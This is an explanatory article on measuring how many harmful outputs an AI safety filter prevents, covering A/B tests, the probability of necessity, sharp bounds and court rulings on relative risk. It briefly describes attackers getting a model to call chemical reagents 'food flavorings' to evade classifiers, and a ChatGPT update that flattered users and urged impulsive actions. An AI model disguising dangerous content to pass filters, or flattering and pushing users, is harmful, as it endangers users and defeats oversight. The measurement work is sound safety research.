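# Estimating how many harmful outputs an AI safety filter prevents: bounds on the probability of necessity from randomised A/B tests

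## What does it mean for a filter to have prevented a harmful output?

A safety filter is software that blocks, rewrites or reroutes an AI model's inputs or outputs if they are judged harmful. Companies that run chatbots use filters because a model's training does not stop every dangerous or abusive reply. A company can test how well a filter works by running an A/B test, in which it switches the filter on for a random part of its traffic, leaves it off for the rest, and compares how often harmful outputs reach users in the two groups.

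The A/B comparison shows how far harm fell overall, but not how many harmful outputs the filter prevented, because that depends on what would have happened in particular conversations had the filter been off. Statisticians express such claims with the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an exposure, given that both occurred. An A/B test can rarely determine this probability exactly, but it does give lower and upper bounds.

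### What a filter does

A filter usually uses a classifier, a model that reads text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. An input classifier reads the user's message before the main model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. Either can miss things the other would catch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer appeared harmless when classified on its own. In response, the researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an exchange classifier, which reads the output alongside the conversation that led to it and keeps checking while the model writes.

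Designers also have to choose what the system does when the filter flags something. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared several arrangements on 1,250 test conversations that annotators had deliberately loaded with harmful requests. With no filter, a harmful response reached the user in 3.68% of conversations. Blocking flagged responses cut this to 2.40%, blocking flagged inputs to 1.28%, and doing both to 0.96%. The stricter settings also left fewer conversations with a useful answer: fewer than half when blocking flagged inputs, compared with about 86% when blocking flagged responses. In another arrangement, a second model rewrote each flagged response and the filter then checked the rewrite.

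A filter can also rewrite a risky prompt before the main model sees it. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter built for teenage users that does this and attaches guidance on how to answer.

Rerouting sends the request to a different model. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer requests that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By default, the substitute model also handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains, and a block can also occur midway through a reply.

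Blocking an output does not always prevent harm, so the number of flags is not the number of harms prevented. Anthropic warned at the launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

### How an A/B test compares two settings

Some technology companies run hundreds of A/B tests at a time, each with millions of users. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program assigns users to groups at random and keeps each user in the same group on later visits. Random assignment balances the groups' characteristics, so a company can attribute a difference in outcomes to the feature under test. A test of a filter has two groups, or arms, one with the filter on (F = 1) and one with it off (F = 0).

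AI companies also use A/B tests, and the results can mislead them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing new ChatGPT models on a small number of users and measuring thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025 an update did well on these measures but went on to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. None of the measures tracked sycophancy closely enough to reveal the problem. A test of a safety filter can miss harm in the same way, because it measures harm only if a person or program labels the conversations in both arms as harmful or harmless.

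The harm rate in an arm should be the share of *all* its conversations that contain a harmful output, including those where the filter blocked everything. Hu and colleagues point out that a rate computed only over the responses users saw can fall just because a filter blocks more traffic. Throughout, h1 is the harm rate with the filter on and h0 is the rate with it off.

### Two outcomes for every conversation

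The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation for this problem in 1923. Each conversation has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is 1 if the conversation would yield a harmful output with the filter on, and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is defined the same way with the filter off. The company sees only Y(1) for a conversation in the filter-on arm and only Y(0) for one in the filter-off arm.

This treats both outcomes as if they existed before the experiment began, with the filter setting determining only which one we observe. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, concede that the idea has often caused consternation, but they say its critics never produced a real example in which it gave misleading results. Language models add a complication because they choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer one time and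 a harmful one the next. Greenland and Robins note that the theory can accommodate randomness by giving each unit a pair of probabilities instead of a pair of fixed outcomes. The tables below instead treat the random draws as another fixed fact about the conversation, which makes counting simpler.

Two outcomes with two possible values each make four kinds of conversation. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, set them out in what they call a "Science table", which for a filter looks like this:

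| | Filter off: harmful, Y(0) = 1 | Filter off: harmless, Y(0) = 0 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter on: harmful, Y(1) = 1** | harmful either way | induced harm | h1 |
| **Filter on: harmless, Y(1) = 0** | prevented harm | harmless either way | 1 − h1 |
| **Column total** | h0 | 1 − h0 | 1 |

A *prevented harm* is a conversation that would be harmful without the filter and harmless with it. An *induced harm* is one that would be harmless without the filter and harmful with it, as might happen if a rewrite dropped a crisis helpline from a reply to someone in distress. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching epidemiology, lists epidemiologists' names for the four possible types: doomed (harmful either way), causal (induced), preventive (prevented) and immune (harmless either way).

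The table also shows what the usual A/B result measures. The left column adds up to h0, which is harmful-either-way plus prevented. The top row adds up to h1, which is harmful-either-way plus induced. Subtract the second from the first and the conversations that are harmful either way cancel, leaving

h0 − h1 = share of prevented harm − share of induced harm.

This is the *net reduction*. It equals the share of prevented harm only if the filter induces none.

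### Why the test reveals the margins and not the inside

If a conversation in the filter-on arm turns out harmful, it belongs in the top row, but we can't tell from its transcript whether it would have been harmful anyway or whether the filter caused the harm. If it turns out harmless, it belongs in the bottom row, which contains the prevented harms along with a vast number of conversations that would have been harmless without the filter too. The filter-off arm instead shows which column a conversation belongs in. A harmful conversation there is one the filter would have either stopped or missed, and a harmless one might have become harmful with the filter on.

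Randomisation lets the company estimate the table's margins. Because a coin toss assigns conversations to arms regardless of what would happen in them, the filter-on arm is a fair sample of how all conversations would go with the filter, and its harm rate estimates h1 for the whole traffic. The filter-off arm estimates h0 in the same way. The four inner cells depend on how the two outcomes pair up within single conversations, but the test observes only one outcome per conversation. A larger test would estimate the margins more precisely but still wouldn't show how the outcomes pair up.

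An invented example gives the problem a size. A company puts one million conversations in each arm. It finds 400 harmful ones with the filter off and 100 with it on. Taking these figures as the true rates and leaving sampling error aside, h0 is 0.04%, h1 is 0.01%, and the net reduction is 300 per million. Here is one way to fill in the table for a million conversations:

| Filter induces no harm | Off: harmful | Off: harmless | Total |
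|---|---|---|---|
| **On: harmful** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **On: harmless** | 300 | 999,600 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |

And here is another:

| Filter induces 100 harms | Off: harmful | Off: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On: harmful** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **On: harmless** | 400 | 999,500 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |

The two tables have the same totals, so they predict the same test results. We can turn the first table into the second by replacing 100 conversations that are harmful either way and 100 that are harmless either way with 100 prevented harms and 100 induced harms. This doesn't change the number of harmful conversations with the filter on or the number with it off.

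In the first table, the filter stops 300 of the 400 harmful conversations and misses the other 100, so its engineers should work on catching more. In the second, the filter stops all 400 but causes 100 other harmful outputs, so making it more sensitive could not help and might do damage. Some of the people in those 100 conversations would have been better off without the filter, but the company cannot learn this from its two harm rates.

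Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a starker example from ordinary product testing. Half of users click on the old version of a page and half click on the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. Kallus proves that the data settle such questions only in degenerate cases. One such case would arise here if the company had found no harmful conversations with the filter on. The top row would then be empty, induced harm would be zero, and all 400 would have to be prevented harms. Real filters let a little harm through, so their data don't give this certainty.

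### Responses, conversations and users

So far we have counted conversations, but a company could equally count single responses or whole users, and the same filter can look different depending on which it counts. Tan and colleagues tested their filter on three-turn dialogues and called a dialogue harmful if any of its three responses was. When the filter protected Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models they tested, 5.27% of responses and 13.33% of dialogues were harmful. The response rate doesn't determine the dialogue rate, which also depends on how the harmful responses cluster. Without the filter, 18.36% of that model's responses were harmful, which in three-turn dialogues could mean that anywhere from 18% to 55% of dialogues were harmful.

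Counting users can give a different rate from counting messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages, but among about 0.07% of users active in a given week. Those figures measure distress among users, not harmful replies, but rates of harmful replies can differ in the same way. In the example, the net reduction of 300 conversations might involve 300 people or a few persistent users.

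Whether the filter prevented anything can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, the filter blocks the response, and the user rewords the request and gets the answer. The filter prevented a harmful output if we count responses, but not if we count conversations, because the conversation was harmful with or without the filter.

Single responses also fit the theory badly, because once a filter blocks or rewrites one turn, the later turns change too. Tan and colleagues feed the rewritten prompt and its answer back into the dialogue history, and Anthropic's switch to another model normally lasts for the rest of the conversation. The fourth response with the filter on and the fourth with it off may answer different questions, so pairing them makes little sense. The running example uses whole conversations as the unit because they have a common starting point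 under both settings.

A company may randomise one unit and count another. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that most online experiments randomise by user. It adds that products for businesses often have to randomise by account so that colleagues get the same features, and that some services randomise by single request or page view because they cannot track visitors. A company that assigns users and then counts conversations has fewer independent observations than conversations. In the running example, the company assigns each conversation separately.

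### What the example takes for granted

The reasoning above depends on assignment being random. Greenland and Robins caution that even perfect randomisation leaves some chance differences between two groups, though large ones become less likely as the groups grow. The reasoning also depends on every label being correct, so that the 400 and the 100 are exactly the conversations in which a harmful output reached the user.

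The remaining assumption is that one conversation's assignment has no effect on the outcome of another. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and it is the least likely of the three to hold. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most of the experiments web platforms run to compare machine learning models violate it. Chatbot experiments can violate it when the chatbot remembers its users. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its sycophancy worse, so one conversation can affect the next. If the filter is on for the first conversation and off for the second, the second no longer reliably shows what would happen without the filter.

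## Which probability describes the filter's contribution?

Even if all three assumptions hold, "the filter prevented it" can mean several things, and each has its own probability. In the running example, these probabilities range from about 0.03% to 100%, so a company has to decide which one it means before reporting a number.

### Necessity, sufficiency, and both together

In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for any exposure and outcome that either occur or don't. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, the online edition of a conference paper from 2000, restate them:

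- The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to cases where the exposure and the outcome both occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to cases where neither occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the exposure.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) applies to all cases. It is the probability that the outcome would occur with the exposure and would not occur without it.

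In a drug trial the exposure is obviously the drug. With a filter we have to choose. What exposes people to harmful outputs is the filter's absence, so let the exposure be "filter off" and the outcome "harmful output". The definitions become

PNS = P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0) = θ

PN = P(Y(1) = 0, given that the filter was off and the output harmful) = θ/h0

PS = P(Y(0) = 1, given that the filter was on and the output harmless) = θ/(1 − h1)

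Here θ is the share of all conversations that are prevented harms, the lower-left cell of the Science table. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen, 2023) calls the same quantity the probability of benefit for a medical treatment.

Both fractions rely on random assignment, which makes each arm representative of all traffic. The table's left column contains a fraction h0 of that traffic, its bottom row contains a fraction 1 − h1, and the prevented harms are in both.

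We could just as well have taken "filter on" as the exposure and "harmless" as the outcome. PNS would still be θ, but PN and PS would swap, making PN θ/(1 − h1) and PS θ/h0. Each fraction is therefore the PN under one of the two choices, so calling either one "the PN" is ambiguous. We use the names below to distinguish them.

| Quantity | Formula | Running example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
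| **Share of prevented harm** | θ | 300 to 400 per million | How often does the filter turn a harmful conversation into a harmless one? |
| **Preventable share** | θ/h0 | 75% to 100% | This conversation had no filter and was harmful. Would the filter have prevented that? |
| **Necessity of the filter** | θ/(1 − h1) | about 0.03% to 0.04% | This conversation had the filter and was harmless. Would it have been harmful without it? |

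The two tables in the running example give θ values of 300 and 400 per million, and every other table with the same totals gives a value within that range.

### The same numerator over 400 or over 999,900

The preventable share is the number of prevented harms divided by 400 conversations. The necessity of the filter is that same number divided by 999,900, so the preventable share is about 2,500 times as large.

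The filter prevents harmful outputs in 300 to 400 conversations per million, at least three-quarters of the harmful outputs that would otherwise reach users. If the company announces that its filter "was necessary in at least 75% of cases", a reader who takes "cases" to mean safe conversations would credit the filter with the safety of about 750,000 conversations per million. A critic could make the opposite mistake by noticing that at most one harmless conversation in 2,500 was harmless because of the filter, and concluding that the filter does almost nothing.

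Adding harmless traffic also changes the necessity of the filter. Suppose the company adds a second product with another million conversations per arm, all harmless with or without the filter. The filter prevents as many harms as before, and the preventable share stays at 75% to 100%, but the necessity of the filter falls by half. The preventable share is therefore safer for comparing filters across products, though it can also change if the kinds of harmful request differ.

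The preventable share and the filter's probability of necessity are closer when harm is common. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) work through an invented simulation of an online community in *From Plausible to Causal*, in which a bot replies to the first uncivil message in a thread. Without the bot, 30% of threads escalate to severe harassment, and with it 8% do. Assuming that the bot never provokes an escalation, they calculate that its absence has a PN of 0.73 and a PS of 0.24. In filter terms, the preventable share is 73% and the bot's probability of necessity is 24%.

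Goyal and colleagues recommend PN to moderators and legal teams, who look back at particular incidents, and PS to platform designers, who choose policies. But PS would mislead a designer choosing a safety filter, because it makes any filter against a rare harm look worthless. With 400 harmful conversations per million, even a perfect filter has a PS of only 0.04%, since nearly every conversation would have been harmless anyway. Goyal and colleagues also recommend calculating the probabilities at several thresholds of severity. This advice suits safety filters better, because a filter may stop most of the worst outputs and few of the mild ones.

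An engineer who wants to reduce needless blocking needs to know how often a flag was justified, which neither fraction measures. Suppose the filter flags 2,000 conversations per million and doesn't affect the rest. All the prevented harms must then be among those 2,000, so they make up 15% to 20% of the flagged conversations.

### What the attributable fraction leaves out

An A/B test directly gives the *attributable fraction*, which looks much like a PN. It is 1 − h1/h0, the net reduction as a share of the harm rate without the filter. In the example it is 1 − 100/400, or 75%. Epidemiologists usually calculate it from the *relative risk*, the rate of the outcome with the exposure divided by the rate without it. Here the relative risk is h0/h1 = 4, so the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/4.

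The preventable share is 1 minus the ratio of harmful-either-way conversations to h0. The attributable fraction replaces the harmful-either-way conversations with all of h1, which also includes any harms the filter induced. The attributable fraction therefore equals the preventable share if the filter induces no harm and understates it otherwise. In the table with 100 induced harms, the attributable fraction is still 75%, but the preventable share is 100%.

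Tian and Pearl consider "attributable fraction" a misnomer, because the formula contains only observed rates and cannot measure attribution without causal assumptions. They show that the fraction equals PN if nothing confounds exposure with outcome and the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. Randomisation ensures the first condition but not the second, monotonicity, which here means that the filter never induces harm.

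In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland describes equating the two quantities without qualification as one of the most common errors expert witnesses make. By then, the error had entered judicial precedents and legislation.

Tian and Pearl also show that the attributable fraction can be very inaccurate for someone who chose the exposure. In their hypothetical lawsuit, a Mr. A died after voluntarily taking a drug. A randomised trial found 16 deaths per thousand with the drug and 14 without, which gives an attributable fraction of 12.5%. A separate study found 2 deaths among 1,000 people who chose the drug and 28 among 1,000 who declined it. Across all 2,000 people, those 28 deaths are 14 per thousand, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. The people who declined the drug therefore account for every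 death that would have occurred without it, so none of those who chose it would have died without it. Ignoring sampling error, the probability that the drug killed Mr. A is 100%.

Something similar could happen with a filter if customers set its strength themselves. Customers who turn it off may have unusual traffic, so a preventable share estimated from randomly assigned conversations may not apply to them.

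### The "doubling of the risk" rule

The difference between PN and the attributable fraction has decided lawsuits. In many civil cases the plaintiff has to show that the defendant "more probably than not" caused the injury, which lawyers read as a probability above 50%. If PN were always 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, it would exceed 50% exactly when RR exceeded 2. Some American courts have adopted a relative risk above 2 as the threshold for meeting this standard.

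A well-known instance is the 1995 appeal ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (43 F.3d 1311). Families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, over children born with shortened or missing limbs. Such defects occur in about one birth per thousand without the drug. The court held that the families' statistics had to show a rate above two per thousand among mothers who took it, and none of their experts put the rate that high. It added that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

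A federal court in California likewise required a doubling of the risk in 2004, in litigation over silicone breast implants (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025, *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*). Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a 1982 ruling that applied the rule to swine flu vaccinations, but also a 1999 appeal ruling that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

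The rule is right that a relative risk above 2 puts PN above 50%, because without confounding PN is at least 1 − 1/RR. But this is only a lower bound, so PN may still exceed 50% when the relative risk is below 2. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, makes this point about a South Korean Supreme Court ruling on smoking and lung cancer. A relative risk of 20 makes causation at least 95% probable, but one below 2 does not by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not.

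The running example shows how badly the rule can fail in this direction. Suppose a user received a harmful output while the filter was on and blames the filter. The exposure is now the filter, so the relative risk is h1/h0, or 0.25. By the *Daubert* court's reasoning, such a low figure would count heavily against the user. Both tables have this relative risk, but the PN for the user's complaint is 100% in the table with 100 induced harms, where the filter caused every harmful output in its arm, and 0% in the table with no induced harm.

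In an example from Zhang and colleagues, PN must be above 50% given the data, even though the exposure lowers the risk overall. Half the population is susceptible, and in that group 40% of exposed people and 10% of unexposed people have the outcome. In the other half, the figures are 10% and 80%. Overall, the exposure cuts the rate from 45% to 25%, a relative risk of 5/9. Among 200 exposed people, 100 from each group, 50 have the outcome, and 40 of those are susceptible. Without the exposure, only about 10 of the 100 susceptible people would have had it, so at least 30 of the 50 cases, or 60%, would not have occurred. A filter could produce this pattern if its rewrites made answers worse for users in one language while protecting everyone else.

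PN and relative risk can also differ because of timing. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) notes that courts treat an exposure as a cause if, without it, the injury would have happened later or not at all. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people. One dies during the study but would have died later in the same study without the exposure, and the other survives either way. The relative risk is 1, because one in two dies with or without the exposure, even though the exposure brought that death forward. Similarly, if a filter delays a dangerous answer from the second turn to the tenth and the company counts whole conversations, the conversation is harmful either way and θ does not reflect the delay.

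Broadbent also points out that PN misses causes that have a backup. Smoking may cause cancer in someone whose genes would have produced it anyway, and PN does not count such cases. Filters often have backups too. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, blocking flagged inputs cut the share of harmful conversations by 2.40 percentage points, and blocking flagged responses cut it by 1.28. These add up to 3.68 points, the entire share of conversations that were harmful. Using both blocks cut it by only 2.72 points, because either block alone would have stopped some of the same conversations. Removing just one block would change nothing in those conversations, so neither was necessary by itself. A company should therefore say whether "filter off" means removing one component or the whole system.

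In a footnote to *Daubert* (*43 F.3d 1311*), the judges concede that their rule will deny damages to some people whom a drug injured, and they call some unfairness inevitable when courts must rely on probabilities. In another footnote, they allow a plaintiff to combine a relative risk below 2 with evidence about their own case. For a harmful output, that evidence might be the transcript and the filter's log, which could show that a rewrite removed a warning from a safe answer.

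### Should a decision depend on outcomes nobody can observe?

Some statisticians think it is a mistake to base decisions on counterfactual probabilities. Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference can do without potential outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, apply that view to medicine and call the alternative "dangerously misguided". They say a doctor should compare recovery rates with and without treatment among patients similar to their own, and choose the option with the higher rate. This maximises the number of recoveries.

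Their main target is work by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who argue that two treatments with the same average effect can differ in how many people they harm. In the disputed example, a trial finds that 49% of both women and men recover with the treatment and 21% recover without it. Mueller and Pearl add data on what patients chose for themselves and calculate that the treatment helps 28% of women and harms none, but helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

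Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic, given its assumptions, and ask how a doctor should use it. A cautious doctor might treat patients only if their chance of benefit is at least three times their chance of harm. The men's chance of benefit (49%) is less than three times their chance of harm (21%), so the doctor leaves them untreated, and 21% of them recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. They also doubt that the trial patients, the patients who chose for themselves and the patient now seeing the doctor are alike enough for the calculation to apply.

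The case for looking at individuals does not depend on that calculation. Kallus imagines a change to an online product where each user's outcomes with the old and new versions are like two independent coin tosses. The average effect is zero, but a quarter of users go from a good outcome to a bad one. Kallus argues that a company cannot honestly call such a change harmless, and that those losses may later hurt the company through its users' behaviour or its reputation.

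*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) answers Dawid and Senn more directly. It derives decisions that take counterfactual outcomes into account from a set of axioms, and concludes that they form a coherent framework. It adds that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. This answers the objection that such decisions are confused, but it doesn't show that anyone *should* give extra weight to induced harm. A company that does so still has to defend accepting more harmful outputs in total.

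In the running example, the net reduction is 300 per million in both tables, so Dawid and Senn would turn the filter on in both. Suppose the company considers inducing a harm worse than failing to prevent one, and counts each induced harm as w prevented harms. Turning the filter on is then better for any w if it induces no harm, and better for w below 4 if it prevents 400 harms and induces 100. Only a company that considers one induced harm worse than four prevented ones would need to know which table is true, and it cannot find out from an A/B test. If it switched the filter off to be safe, 400 conversations per million would be harmful instead of 100.

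Dawid and Senn therefore have much the stronger argument about whether to launch. They are less convincing about what to do after the launch, when one table implies that the filter should be more sensitive and the other that its rewrites should be better. They could fairly reply that the company should build both improvements and run another A/B test. But engineers have limited time, and an estimate of induced harm would help them decide which to build first.

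Their argument also does not address questions about the past. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Alice, who took a drug for three years and developed diabetes. Deciding whether someone like Alice should take the drug is a question about its effects, but asking whether Alice would be healthy without it concerns the cause of something that has already happened, which comparing average rates cannot answer. Dawid has also worked on questions about causes. In 2017 he and other colleagues used information about individuals to derive narrower bounds on PN, which suggests that he objects to using counterfactuals for decisions rather than to asking about them at all.

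A remaining philosophical objection is that the pair Y(1) and Y(0) may not exist. Dawid and Senn think the pair makes sense only if the state of the world fixes everything that will happen, and Gabriel and colleagues note that other researchers also consider it unreasonable to assume knowledge of how the two outcomes are related. The randomness in language models' answers strengthens this objection.

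*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) discusses a way to keep PN meaningful when outcomes are random. This approach holds the actual outcome fixed and treats the outcome under the other setting as random, with the two independent given the actual circumstances. Suppose we apply it to the running example and assume, unrealistically, that every conversation has the same risk. A harmful conversation in the filter-off arm would then have a 99.99% chance of being harmless with the filter, which puts θ at almost 400 per million. If instead the 100 harmful conversations in the filter-on arm came from requests that always get past the filter and would also succeed without it, θ would be 300 per million. So θ remains uncertain when outcomes are random, because we don't know how much conversations differ in risk or whether the draws with and without the filter are independent.

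### What launch, audit, liability and fairness require

To decide whether to launch the filter, the company needs to know the net reduction in harmful outputs, which the A/B test estimates directly, and the filter's drawbacks, such as the useful answers it blocks. The company needs θ only if it gives induced harm a weight of 4 or more.

To check a claim that the filter "prevents" a certain share of harmful outputs, an auditor needs the preventable share. The company could truthfully report at least 75%, but should report a single figure only if it also defends an assumption about induced harm. If the claim is a count, the auditor needs θ times the number of filtered conversations. At ten million conversations a day, the filter in the example prevents between 3,000 and 4,000 harmful ones daily.

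The probability relevant to liability depends on who is complaining. Goyal and colleagues describe legal teams asking whether a platform's failure to act was responsible for an outcome. If the company left the filter off and a conversation turned out harmful, the relevant probability is the preventable share. That share is at least 75% wherever θ lies in its range, so it passes the "more probable than not" threshold, at least for randomly assigned conversations. If a user blames the filter itself, the probability can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the A/B test helps neither side and the transcript matters far more.

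Judging whether the filter is fair requires knowing the amount of induced harm, θ − (h0 − h1), which in the example lies between 0 and 100 conversations per million, and having some idea of whose conversations they are. Comparing the net reduction across languages or age groups can reveal a group that the filter harms on average. Kallus treats harm to individuals separately from the welfare of observable groups, because a group can benefit on average while some of its members are harmed. For example, a filter could reduce harmful replies to teenagers overall and still turn some safe answers to teenagers in distress into dangerous ones.

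## What can the two arms of an A/B test establish on their own?

The harm rates in the two arms are enough to calculate the ranges given so far, such as 300 to 400 prevented harms per million conversations. The calculation requires only the Science table and the fact that none of its cells can be negative.

### Deriving the bounds

Once we pick a value for θ, the share of prevented harm, the totals fix the other three cells by subtraction. The left column adds up to h0, so conversations that are harmful either way make up h0 − θ. The top row adds up to h1, so induced harm makes up h1 − (h0 − θ), which equals θ − (h0 − h1). The bottom row adds up to 1 − h1, so conversations that are harmless either way make up 1 − h1 − θ.

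| | Filter off: harmful | Filter off: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter on: harmful** | h0 − θ | θ − (h0 − h1) | h1 |
| **Filter on: harmless** | θ | 1 − h1 − θ | 1 − h1 |
| **Total** | h0 | 1 − h0 | 1 |

Each cell must be at least zero, which puts four limits on θ:

- Prevented harm: θ ≥ 0
- Induced harm: θ ≥ h0 − h1
- Harmful either way: θ ≤ h0
- Harmless either way: θ ≤ 1 − h1

Together they give

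max(0, h0 − h1) ≤ θ ≤ min(h0, 1 − h1).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how often two events can coincide when we know only how often each one happens. In the running example, with 400 harmful conversations per million without the filter and 100 with it, θ lies between 300 and 400 per million.

Tian and Pearl reach the same bounds by linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity under linear constraints. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, use linear programs to include whatever a researcher knows about the causal structure, which can narrow the bounds.

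The bounds are also sharp, meaning that the two harm rates cannot support a narrower interval. If the filter prevents 337 harms per million conversations, for example, the table has 337 prevented harms, 37 induced harms, 63 conversations that are harmful either way and 999,563 that are harmless either way. No cell is negative and the totals match the test. Because a coin toss assigns the conversations, traffic with this table would produce the same two harm rates. The same construction works for every other value in the interval, including 300 and 400, so the harm rates cannot rule any of them out. A larger test could not do so either because, as Kallus notes, sharp bounds are the most that anyone could learn from an infinite sample.

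The bounds still hold if a language model's random choices are not fixed facts about a conversation. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* proves that models with irreducible chance allow the same combinations of the two outcomes as models without it, so bounds that assume nothing further are unchanged. Knowing something about the chance can narrow them. Suppose no conversation has more than a 50% risk of harm with the filter off, and the random draws under the two settings are independent once we hold everything else about the conversation fixed. Then no more than half of the 100 conversations that are harmful with the filter on would also be harmful with it off, so the filter would prevent at least 350 of the 400 harms that occur with it off.

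### From shares to probabilities and counts

Dividing the bounds on θ by h0 gives bounds on the preventable share:

max(0, 1 − h1/h0) ≤ θ/h0 ≤ min(1, (1 − h1)/h0)

Dividing by 1 − h1 gives bounds on the necessity of the filter:

max(0, h0 − h1)/(1 − h1) ≤ θ/(1 − h1) ≤ min(1, h0/(1 − h1))

In the example these are 75% to 100% and about 0.03% to 0.04%.

In 50 million conversations like those in the test, the filter prevents between 15,000 and 20,000 harmful ones. The lower figure is the net reduction, and the higher one applies if the filter also causes 5,000 harmful conversations.

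The upper bound on the preventable share is 100% whenever h0 + h1 is at most 1, because the filter-on arm then has enough harmless conversations to include every conversation that would have been harmful without the filter. Ordinary traffic always meets this condition, and Tian and Pearl remark that the upper bound on PN is usually 1. A company therefore cannot show from such a test that its filter misses anything, since the filter could have caused all 100 harmful conversations in the filter-on arm.

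The upper bound drops below 100% only when harm is very common, as it might be in a test with hostile prompts. Suppose 90% of such conversations are harmful without the filter and 30% are harmful with it. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of conversations are harmful with or without the filter. The filter then prevents harm in 60% to 70% of conversations, and the preventable share is between 67% and 78%.

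### Why a strong filter gets a narrow interval

When harm is rare and the filter reduces it, the upper bound on θ is h0 and the lower bound is h0 − h1. The width of the interval is the difference:

h0 − (h0 − h1) = h1

The uncertainty about prevented harm is therefore exactly as large as the harm rate that remains with the filter on. We are unsure of θ only to the extent that we are unsure of induced harm, and every induced harm is a harmful output in the filter-on arm. If that arm has 100 harmful conversations per million, the filter cannot have induced harm in more than 100 per million.

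*ε-Identifiability of Causal Quantities* (Li, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a margin of error. Applied to filters, its theorem implies that θ is within ε of h0 − ε whenever h1 is at most 2ε. In the example, ε is 50 per million, so θ is 350 per million, give or take 50. The company doesn't need the exact value of h1, only an upper bound.

ε can be small even when the company has learned little. When h0 is at most 2ε, the same theorem puts θ within ε of ε, which only restates that θ lies between 0 and h0. With 400 harmful conversations per million, that margin is only 0.02 percentage points even for a filter that does nothing. The preventable share is a better guide, because its interval has width h1/h0, the fraction of the harm rate that remains. The interval is 75% to 100% for a filter that cuts harm by 75%, 90% to 100% for one that cuts it by 90%, and 99% to 100% for one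 that cuts it by 99%. None of these intervals requires monotonicity.

A stronger filter can raise the lower bound on the preventable share considerably. If the harm rates that Hu and colleagues measured had come from the arms of an A/B test, blocking both inputs and responses would have cut the rate from 3.68% to 0.96%, putting the preventable share between 74% and 100%. Blocking responses alone would have cut the rate to 2.40%, putting the share between 35% and 100%.

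For any pair of harm rates, the width of the interval for θ equals the smallest of the table's four totals: h0, h1, 1 − h0 and 1 − h1. In the example, the smallest is the filter-on harm rate, but with other harm rates it can be a different total.

### Four possible test results

The table below keeps the harm rate without the filter at 400 per million and varies the rate with it.

| Harmful per million, off / on | Net reduction | Prevented harm (θ) | Induced harm | Preventable share | Prevented in 50 million |
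|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **400 / 100** | 300 | 300 to 400 | 0 to 100 | 75% to 100% | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| **400 / 380** | 20 | 20 to 400 | 0 to 380 | 5% to 100% | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| **400 / 400** | 0 | 0 to 400 | 0 to 400 | 0% to 100% | 0 to 20,000 |
| **400 / 500** | −100 | 0 to 400 | 100 to 500 | 0% to 100% | 0 to 20,000 |

If 400 conversations are harmful without the filter and 380 are harmful with it, the test shows little more than a slight net benefit. The filter might stop 20 harmful conversations and miss 380, or stop all 400 and cause 380 new ones.

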